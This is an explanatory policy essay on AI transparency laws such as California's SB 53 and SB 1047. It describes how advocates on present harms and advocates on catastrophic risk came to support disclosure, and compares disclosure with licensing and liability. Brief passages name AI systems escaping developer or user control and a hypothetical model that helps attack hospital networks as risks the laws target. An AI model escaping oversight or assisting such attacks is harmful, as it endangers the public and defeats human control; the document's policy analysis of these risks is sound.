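# AI transparency laws as common ground between advocates on present harms and advocates on catastrophic risk

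## Advocates on present harms, advocates on catastrophic risk, and the laws they debate

An AI transparency law requires companies that build AI systems to tell the public or the government what they have built, how they tested it and what has gone wrong with it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do this for the most powerful models, and other statutes cover the data used for training. Two groups of advocates have backed such laws, though they have argued for years about which dangers of AI deserve attention first. Harms-focused advocates work on damage that AI already does, for example to children, workers, artists, privacy or people who face discrimination. Safety-focused advocates work on catastrophes that might result if more advanced systems help people build weapons, enable large-scale cyberattacks or escape human control.

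### The two groups

Former ethical AI researchers from Google founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit whose head of research, Alex Hanna, thinks the most worrying harms of AI are commonplace ones. KQED reported in 2024 that Hanna, responding to SB 1047, a bill on the largest models, faulted California lawmakers for putting too much effort into existential risk. The governor later vetoed the bill. Hanna would have preferred that lawmakers consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations. TechEquity, another California group focused on present harms, lobbied that year for AB 2930. The original bill would have banned discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care, with a $25,000 fine per violation, and required developers to submit impact assessments to the state's Civil Rights Department. Harms-focused groups therefore already wanted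 developers to report to government, in addition to a ban on discriminatory AI.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects society, also worries that Google and Microsoft may come to dominate the American AI market and that creative workers may lose their jobs. She wants enforcement "in the here and now". The research institute Data & Society made broader demands in *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), rejecting self-regulation by the industry and calling for binding rules that start from people's rights. It proposed building on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that the White House had published in October 2022 and that still lacked enforcement power.

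The best-known safety-focused organisation is probably the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with funding from Elon Musk's foundation. Hendrix (2023) reported in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* that the institute says its mission is to steer transformative technologies away from "extreme, large-scale risks". PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, wants an international AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and wants nobody to train powerful general systems unless their safety can be guaranteed. The same month, the Center for AI Safety, in California, published a one-sentence statement in which it ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts and the heads of several AI companies signed it.

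Some organisations don't fit either label well. Encode Justice, a youth-led group, joined the Future of Life Institute in an October 2023 letter that supported licensing, and its title referred to addressing "both present harms and emerging threats". The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), which works on civil rights and civil liberties, also sent California detailed comments on a draft report about frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems.

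Academic research shows how far apart the two traditions otherwise are. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences. Over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide to two complaints. Ethics researchers object that speculation about unlikely disasters draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, while engineers may find calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" too vague to build into a model.

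Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify some 3,500 papers by how each treated the other field. The model labelled 95.4% as "disengagement", a label a paper can get simply by never mentioning the other field, as most technical papers would not. It labelled only 32 as outright confrontation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two fields' concerns overlap considerably on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. These findings are about scholars, not lobbyists, and people who share a concern may still want different laws.

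### One model under three kinds of law

Legislators can act on either set of worries through disclosure, licensing or liability. A hypothetical company, Larkfield, has trained a general-purpose model and plans to release it on 1 June. Its testers have noticed that, with some coaxing, the model helps a user break into a hospital's network, and that it marks down job applicants with foreign-sounding names when an employer asks it to rank them.

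A disclosure mandate, or transparency mandate, is a legal duty to publish information or report it to government. Under such a mandate, Larkfield releases the model on 1 June as planned, together with a document about its tests, and needs nobody's approval. If someone uses the model to attack a hospital in August, the company reports the event to a state office. Larkfield breaks the law if it stays silent or lies, but not by releasing a model with known faults. What it must disclose depends on which risks the statute lists. If the statute covers only catastrophic risks, Larkfield may have to report the hacking result and can leave out the hiring result.

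Licensing means that a developer needs government permission before training or releasing a model. Larkfield sends its results to a regulator, who may ask for more tests, attach conditions or refuse. If the regulator has doubts about the hospital problem, Larkfield cannot release the model on 1 June.

Liability is legal responsibility to pay for, or face a penalty for, harm that a model causes. Under liability alone, Larkfield files nothing and needs no one's approval. The law comes into play when a hospital or a rejected applicant sues. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, contrasts approaches that focus on the technology, such as product liability, with negligence, which focuses on the people who designed and tested it. In a product liability case, the two sides would argue about whether Larkfield's model was defective, while in a negligence case they would argue about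 whether its staff took reasonable care once they had seen the test results.

LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide to policy tools, separates measures that prevent harm from measures that respond to it. Licensing is preventive, while liability applies after harm occurs, although the threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful beforehand. Disclosure fits neither category neatly. Larkfield publishes its results before anyone gets hurt, but someone else, perhaps a customer, a journalist or a prosecutor, has to read them and act.

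Disclosure laws differ in what they make a developer hand over, and to whom:

- Safety frameworks: a developer's written account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk.
- Model documentation: a published description of a model's uses, limits, tests and risks, often under the name "model card" or "system card".
- Training data summaries: a published description of the data that a developer used to train a model.
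- Incident reports: notice to a public authority that something has gone wrong with a model.
- Confidential filings: information that a developer must give to government but not to the public.

### The pause letter and the reply

An early sign that disclosure might suit both groups came from a dispute. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter proposed that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not pause quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

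The letter also listed measures for policymakers, including new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks and provenance records to tell real media from synthetic, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions to deal with economic and political disruption.

The first footnote of the "AI pause" letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised the environmental impact and biases of large language models. The four, who did not welcome the citation, responded on 31 March 2023 with DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*. They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and follow from what people and corporations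 do with automated systems, so regulation should focus on "transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices".

The harms they named were the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduced this list. They also wrote that accountability belongs "not with the artifacts but with their builders", in a passage that Axbom (2023), a writer on digital ethics, reposted the same day. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and said they had proposed these themselves in 2021. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned out the good proposals.

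Bender had already gone through the letter paragraph by paragraph on social media. She accepted liability, as long as it fell on people and corporations and nobody spoke as if the AI had done the harm by itself. She also accepted public research funding, but wanted to prioritize fields outside computer science. When the signatories claimed that no one can understand or reliably control the new systems, she replied that outsiders would be much better placed to study them if the laboratories were open about training data, model architecture and training regimes.

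| Demand | The pause letter | The Stochastic Parrots authors | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | At least six months | Not a demand | None |
| Marking synthetic media | Watermarks and provenance records | The same, as proposed in 2021 | Full |
| Openness about how companies build AI | Indirect: outside audits, government tracking | A central aim of regulation | Partial |
| Responsibility for harm | Liability for "AI-caused harm" | Accountability of the builders | Large |
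| Labour | Institutions to handle disruption | An end to exploitative practices | Slight |

Agreement on transparency was limited. The word "transparent" occurs once in the body of the letter, next to "robust" and "loyal" in a list of qualities that developers should give their systems. The signatories did not ask for a law requiring companies to publish documents, whereas the Stochastic Parrots authors wanted regulators to demand transparency from the companies themselves. Still, auditors need access to information and plaintiffs need evidence, so anyone who supported the letter's other proposals had good reason to want disclosure as well. Hendrix noted that Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who thought the letter's hypotheticals poorly grounded, nonetheless told reporters that he strongly endorsed independent access to large models and audits of them.

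People divided over the pause less cleanly than the table shows. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Hendrix that he liked the idea of a pause but wanted it also to cover systems already in use and to acknowledge the harm they were doing. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that its pause would leave those systems alone. Data & Society objected that the signatories were leaving the industry to set its own benchmarks. That was a little unfair, because the signatories had also asked for new regulators and outside auditors. The institute denied that it was indifferent to present harms and named discrimination, misinformation and effects on labour among them.

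### From a quarrel to a common demand

That June, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly discussed the pause letter in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023) and argued that AI regulation should begin with mandated disclosures. In the same year, the leaders of FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, issued a statement on AI harms and policy. People from both traditions signed it, including Gebru and Myers West as well as Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their agreement is unsurprising because the statement is general. The signatories asked policymakers to use the tools that researchers already had for designing, auditing or resisting AI systems, and endorsed no particular bill.

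The requests had become more specific by 17 September 2024, when former AI company insiders testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Mitchell (2024), one of the four Stochastic Parrots authors, asked for rules on documentation, disclosure and whistleblower protection. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member whose work leans towards the risks of advanced AI, urged the senators to "set transparency requirements", according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety, transparency rules* (2024). The two made similar requests without settling what AI's main danger is.

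No one has settled the dispute since. In May 2026 Bender was still calling the companies' warnings a distraction from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Calls for a pause have meanwhile become more cautious. Signatories of a July 2026 statement asked Washington to support tools that would help the world "pace" AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Fortune, 2026). The lead legislators behind three state laws on frontier models wanted more, and called on the laboratories to work together to remove the risk of catastrophe (Senator Gounardes, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, 2026).

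Both groups have supported disclosure duties, but it is unclear how much their agreement matters. Even a modest law could be very useful if readers can act on the documents it makes public, but it would do little if publishing them became a substitute for fixing problems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy: Three Disclosure Fallacies* (2026) criticizes disclosure policy, as its title suggests, but credits earlier research with making data transparency a cornerstone of AI accountability. A contributor to Tech Policy Press has warned that Congress could pass baseline disclosure rules, bar the states from going further, and leave the public with a law that is as bad as none.

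## Why disclosure duties meet less resistance than licensing or liability

In May 2023 the head of OpenAI asked the United States Senate to create an agency to license powerful AI models, but Congress has not done so. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that relies mainly on disclosure.

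Disclosure duties may meet less resistance for several reasons. They cost companies less, and many companies already publish much of what the laws demand. They spare lawmakers from ruling on disputed science, and people can support them for different reasons. Supporting them also carries little political risk, which may be a bad sign. These explanations are all partly true, but some do not explain why disclosure meets less resistance than liability in particular.

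### The licensing proposals of 2023

The witnesses at the hearing on 16 May 2023 were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The Decoder reported that Altman suggested a new agency that would license models above a certain capability level and could revoke those licences. Marcus wanted an agency that would review models before and after deployment and could recall them, and he asked for more transparency from companies like OpenAI. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Altman and Marcus both also supported an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice supported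 licensing in a joint letter that October.

One objection to licensing is that the largest companies might capture the agency. Officials need expertise to judge whether a model is safe enough, and much of it is held by the companies that would apply for licences. Those companies would help design the tests that smaller rivals would then have to pass. Anyone who shares Sarah Myers West's worry about market dominance therefore has reason to distrust a permit that OpenAI's chief executive requested. Safety-focused advocates have a different reason for distrust, because a captured agency would give dangerous models official approval. Two years before the hearing, in *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) looked for projects that people worried about near-term and long-term risks could share, and listed research on regulatory capture as a priority "whatever one's AI concerns are".

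The other objection concerns open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer that has released such a model cannot take the copies back, so withdrawing its licence achieves little, and a cautious regulator might refuse to grant one. Altman tried to answer this with a threshold high enough to spare startups and open-source developers, but that protects open models only while they remain relatively weak. It also does not settle the disagreement within each group over open release, which lets independent experts examine a model but makes its safeguards easier to remove.

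A disclosure mandate avoids most of these difficulties, because a state office that only receives documents cannot keep a competitor out of the market or forbid an open release. The mandate can still burden small companies with paperwork, but legislators can exempt them, as California did.

### Who opposes liability

Liability has much more support than licensing among advocates focused on present harms. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots," differed with the signatories of the pause letter on other questions, but both sides wanted developers to answer for harm. TechEquity had also lobbied for fines. If the two groups of advocates only had to persuade each other, liability would look about as promising as disclosure.

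The strongest resistance came from industry. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General seek penalties, damages, punitive damages and court orders against developers that broke its rules, but it gave victims no new right to sue, according to the full text in the policy archive AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Opponents still made liability their main target. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup investor Y Combinator and trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress said the bill would stifle small companies, according to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer. They also claimed, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail when other people misused their products. Transformer calls liability the bill's most controversial provision and thinks Newsom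 gave in to industry pressure.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave other reasons, none of them about liability. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a "false sense of security". He complained that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, yet imposed strict standards on the most basic uses of a large model. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He sounded tough on enforcement, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

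A harms-focused advocate such as Alex Hanna could have said some of this. Newsom pointed out that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous thirty days.

But Newsom's first objection, to the size threshold, fits badly with his later decision to sign SB 53. That law also selects models by the computing power used to train them, and it reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. His stated reasons for the 2024 veto may not have been the ones that counted, which leaves room for other explanations, such as lobbying. Or he may have found a crude threshold easier to accept when the companies above it mainly had to publish documents, in which case the choice of instrument mattered.

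### What the two California bills would have cost

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared the bills when it reviewed SB 53 that September. The main differences are these:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training compute | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
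| Release | Forbidden if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No restriction |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down completely | No such duty |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Publication | Safety protocol and audit report, with redactions | Safety framework and transparency report, with redactions |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
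| State body | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would also have required disclosure, and in some ways its disclosure rules were more demanding than SB 53's. In SB 53, Wiener dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. He kept one important duty besides disclosure, which is that large developers must comply with the safety frameworks they publish.

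Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, spent just over $100 million on computing power for its model, about the minimum for SB 1047 to apply. The bill would have capped the penalty at 10% of that cost, or about $10 million, for a first violation and 30%, or about $30 million, for a later one. The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Since that clause applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, a single maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a training run that cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of $100 million and $300 million, while the SB 53 cap would still be $1 million.

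For missing paperwork, however, SB 53 is arguably harsher than SB 1047 would have been. SB 1047's percentage-based fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If Larkfield had published its safety protocol late and nobody had come to harm, the bill specified no fine, although the Attorney General could have sought a court order. Under SB 53, the same lapse carries a fine of up to $1 million. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called that amount excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

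Under SB 1047, a blocked release would probably have cost Larkfield more than the fine. If the company's tests had shown an unreasonable risk that its model would cause mass casualties, for instance by helping attackers shut down hospitals, it could not lawfully have released the model on 1 June, and a court could have enforced the ban. For a company in a close race with its competitors, a delay of several months might well cost more than $10 million.

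Lower costs therefore explain much of the weaker resistance to disclosure laws, but these laws are not inherently cheap. SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million until legislators cut it to address opponents' concerns, so part of the law's low cost was a concession that companies won by resisting it. Earlier in 2025, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which also relies on safety documents and incident reports, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor had not yet acted on it when the committee compared the two bills.

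### Writing existing practice into law

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, as KQED reported. Its letter to the legislature, which it also adapted for its website, is the clearest statement of why a developer might want such a law. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It already published detailed system cards and a policy on how it assesses and limits risk as its models improve, and it said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. Such companies have already done most of the work that SB 53 requires.

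In the letter, Anthropic also gave a reason for a company to want a law. It warned that as models become more powerful, competition may tempt laboratories to cut back on safety work and disclosure. A company that publishes unflattering test results may lose customers to one that keeps quiet. If everyone has to publish, a careful developer is no longer at a disadvantage for being open.

Existing practice cannot be the whole explanation, because it was similar across most laboratories and OpenAI was still uneasy about California's requirements. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with those requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer reports that most frontier companies except Meta had signed the European code, which requires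 them to write safety frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full. Most also published such documents voluntarily, though inconsistently.

SB 53 changes the legal status of those documents. Larkfield could previously announce that it would never release a model before outside experts had tested it, then quietly drop the promise when a rival got ahead. As a large developer under SB 53, it would have to follow its published framework and could face a penalty for a materially false statement about it. This is a real burden, and it gives a company that fears a penalty a reason to promise less. The committee noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, so a vague framework might be enough to comply.

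Anthropic wanted the law to go further. It thought that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, that regulators should be able to update the rules, and that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models.

### Leaving the science open

Legislators who wanted to prevent catastrophes faced a dilemma, which the Assembly committee described by quoting the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. Measures adopted early, on limited evidence, might prove useless or unnecessary, but by the time better evidence was available, it might be too late.

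A disclosure mandate lets legislators act without first deciding who is right about the risk. Two experts might disagree about Larkfield's hacking results, with one thinking the model would make a major attack on hospitals much more likely and the other thinking a capable criminal could already manage without it. Under SB 1047, the company, and eventually perhaps a judge, would have had to decide whether the risk was "unreasonable". SB 53 requires Larkfield to explain how it judges such risks and to summarise what it found, so the experts can keep arguing with more information. This partly meets Newsom's demand for evidence. The experts Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 made a related point when they recalled how the tobacco industry had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer.

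Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", a phrase that slightly overstates how prescriptive SB 1047 was. That bill required cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and audits, but it let developers design their own tests and mostly required them to take reasonable care. A court would have considered, among other things, how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of similar companies. This open-ended standard may have worried companies more than a precise one would have.

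SB 53 also does not avoid technical disputes altogether. Its drafters had to decide that 10^26 operations was the right threshold and that revenue was a sensible way to identify the developers that mattered. The three business groups objected to the revenue test, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. The governor's own experts had used the same example when they cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. Disclosure postpones many scientific disputes, but legislators who want to act on what developers disclose will have to take a position on some of them.

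### Agreeing without sharing reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a bargain of this kind an *incompletely theorized agreement*. People accept the same outcome, and perhaps a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on the deeper principles. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), give the example of protecting endangered species. One person can support a law because she thinks humans have obligations to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein thought that judges routinely do something similar, since they have many cases to decide and no prospect of settling their philosophical differences first.

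Sunstein distinguished agreement on a principle from agreement on a particular rule. Nearly everyone accepts that people should be equal, but they disagree about affirmative action. Agreement on a principle can be sincere and still leave a legislature with nothing to enact. The 2023 FAccT statement was closer to this kind of agreement. Sunstein was more interested in the second kind, in which people who disagree about principles can still agree on a rule. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he wrote that when people get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

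Stix and Maas applied the idea to AI policy well before California considered SB 1047. They thought such agreements were useful when a disagreement looked intractable and a practical problem was urgent, and they believed AI met both conditions. They also argued that policymakers might start to treat a divided community as a set of interest groups. Their examples of possible agreements included rules for military AI, measures against disinformation, and norms for publishing research that someone could misuse. Someone worried about criminals who prey on vulnerable people could support the same publication norms as someone worried about the eventual release of far more advanced systems.

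A union may want to know what a company's AI systems can do because its members' jobs are at stake, while a safety researcher wants to know whether the same company has tested if its systems could help with biological weapons. Both can support a disclosure law without either having to persuade the other. Labor and civil society groups supported SB 53 alongside AI safety groups.

This explanation of why disclosure meets less resistance than liability has a serious weakness, though, because liability can attract an incompletely theorized agreement just as well. One of Sunstein's own examples is strict liability, under which a defendant has to pay for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. Some people favour it because they think it is economically efficient, others because they want to spread losses more fairly, and others because they believe victims have a right to compensation.

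When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), calling the veto a setback for responsible AI development. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action later sponsored SB 53. Their cooperation began before the move to disclosure and continued after the liability provisions were dropped. Sunstein's idea helps explain how such a coalition can form, but not why the governor signed one of its bills and vetoed the other.

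Stix and Maas also identified three weaknesses. An agreement that leaves out the reasons may break down when a new question comes up, because nobody has worked out its limits. A hasty agreement on one policy may end discussions that would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may settle for a vague value, such as "responsible" development, that commits nobody to anything. SB 53 largely avoids the third problem because it specifies documents, deadlines and penalties. The second problem is harder to dismiss, because harms-focused and safety-focused advocates might have found that they both wanted binding safety standards if disclosure had not been so much easier to get.

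### Cheap for politicians

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think the popularity of disclosure laws has little to do with their results. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred laws that require disclosure, covering everyone from pawnbrokers to dog breeders. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that the "political utility" of disclosure explains much of why lawmakers use it so often. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) adds that disclosure suits every ideology and that companies would rather disclose than face regulation. Legislators therefore often pass disclosure laws without opposition.

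Companies may accept disclosure because it changes so little. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* reviews studies of loan terms, medical consent forms and contracts, and concludes that people rarely read the information, often fail to understand it and seldom make better decisions as a result. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) describes how a federal agency used experiments to design a much clearer mortgage form. The form did well in the laboratory, but real borrowers receive at least fifty forms when they take out a mortgage, and the improved one gets lost among them. A disclosure law can also displace regulation that would have worked better. For example, a weak federal law might do this by overriding state laws.

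Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence may apply less to frontier AI, because much of it concerns borrowers or patients who have to make an unfamiliar decision with too much paper in front of them. The likely readers of Larkfield's safety framework are researchers, journalists, officials and lawyers, who may read it as part of their job. There are also few frontier developers, so these readers will not face fifty documents at once. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think expert intermediaries can do their work without a mandate, but that seems doubtful here, because outsiders cannot easily find out what a company learned from testing a model before release. *Defending Disclosure*, a reply to their book in The Regulatory Review, argues more generally that they overlook many situations in which disclosure does seem to work.

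Ben-Shahar and Schneider's political argument is more convincing than their psychological one. California's Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none, much as they would have predicted. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, told Transformer he doubted that requiring AI companies to disclose how they reduce biological risks would make average Americans trust them more, but he still thought the bill might be worth passing.

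A lopsided vote does not prove that a law is useless, however, since legislators also vote unanimously for helpful laws that impose little burden. Companies had little reason to fight a law that would do nothing. Yet the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 even after late amendments had weakened it, while the three business groups wanted further changes. They may have feared what would come next more than the bill itself. One possible reason, which Transformer suggests, is that once companies publish their safety policies, judges and juries can use them to decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry. A disclosure law could thus help plaintiffs win the liability cases that its opponents had tried to prevent.

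### What else changed between the two bills

Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 is the closest thing to a test of these explanations, but the bills differ in more than the choice of policy instrument, most obviously in their politics. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group led by three academics and policy experts: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. Newsom could hardly have vetoed SB 53 without rejecting the advice he had asked for. According to Transformer, the group said little about liability, but its proposals were otherwise similar to the policies Newsom had vetoed.

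The choice of instrument may still have mattered, since the experts may have favoured disclosure for some of the reasons above. Legislators also departed from the report in places. It had stressed independent evaluation, but they dropped the audits that would have been required from 2030. They also raised their revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, although the report had warned against thresholds based on developer size.

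That higher threshold is another possible explanation. Many of SB 1047's critics spoke for small companies, and SB 53 exempts small companies from its heaviest duties. Legislators could have narrowed SB 1047 in the same way and kept its liability provisions, but nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed that bill. The higher threshold may have had only a modest effect, though, because few startups could have spent the $100 million on computing power that brought a new model under SB 1047.

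Public opinion does not help decide between these explanations. Transformer reports wide public support for SB 1047 and cites polls in which most Californian Democrats did not trust AI developers to regulate themselves. A voter with that view might favour disclosure, licensing or liability. Polls would be more useful if respondents had to choose among the three, given the likely costs of each.

The best evidence that liability mattered is how the complaints changed once it was removed. Opponents then talked about needless paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws, mostly in private meetings at Wiener's office instead of in newspapers. They still objected to disclosure, and several of the thirteen changes that the Assembly committee listed after the final round of amendments reduced what developers had to reveal. Legislators simplified the safety frameworks and narrowed the definition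 of a reportable incident. They also decided that a company must send the state a summary of any risk assessment for a model it uses only internally, but need not publish anything about it.

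## California's SB 53: what it requires and who supported it

Most of the ideas in SB 53 come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The report sets out principles for legislators, many of them about how a state can find out what AI companies already know, and endorses no particular bill.

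### The California Report

The experts addressed the dilemma of acting too early or too late by recommending policies that produce evidence in the meantime, such as publication requirements, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harm. They also thought legislators could act on predictions, not only on recorded harm. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

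Drawing on the International AI Safety Report, Bommasani and colleagues listed scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations as risks with clear evidence of harm. They called the evidence unclear but growing for large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. Apart from jobs, the first list roughly matches the concerns of harms-focused advocates, and the second those of safety-focused advocates. The dilemma therefore mostly concerns catastrophic risk, and a harms-focused advocate could reply that nobody needs more evidence of bias before regulating it. The experts understood Newsom's request to be about frontier models, so they did not cover labour or the environmental effects of data centres, and SB 53 is narrower than their report.

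The experts cited tobacco as an example of the harm done when companies withhold research. Tobacco companies suppressed independent studies, which left smokers less able to make informed choices, weakened states' efforts to protect them and led to years of expensive litigation. The experts concluded that AI companies should share their internal risk assessments with policymakers and outside specialists. They did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, since many of these companies had called for transparency and published safety frameworks. The comparison is also imperfect because tobacco companies hid a danger they understood fairly well, whereas AI developers are often unsure what their own models can do.

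Much of the experts' evidence on weapons and hacking came from documents that developers had chosen to publish, and without them the case for a disclosure law would have been harder to make. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Google had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks.

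The experts called their approach "trust but verify". To show why verification was needed, they cited the energy industry, which had documented the risks of climate change internally while outsiders had no independent way to check. They warned that transparency "is not sufficient without a broader ecosystem to complement it", a passage the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted in its July analysis of SB 53. A developer can only disclose what it knows, and developers don't fully understand their own technology. Outside evaluators are far more numerous, come from more varied backgrounds and need not have commercial ties to the company. The experts therefore also wanted protection for whistleblowers and a reporting system for harmful events, which SB 53 includes, and legal protection for independent evaluators, which it does not.

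### Who and what the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot avoid the law by splitting its training into stages. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so the category can include a small laboratory with a rich parent company.

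Neither test measures what a model can do. As training becomes more efficient, a developer may be able to build a dangerous model with too few operations for the law to require a transparency report. Legislators partly anticipated this and required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions, although only the Legislature can change them.

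The definition of catastrophic risk matters even more, because nearly everything that a large developer has to disclose depends on it. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
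- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

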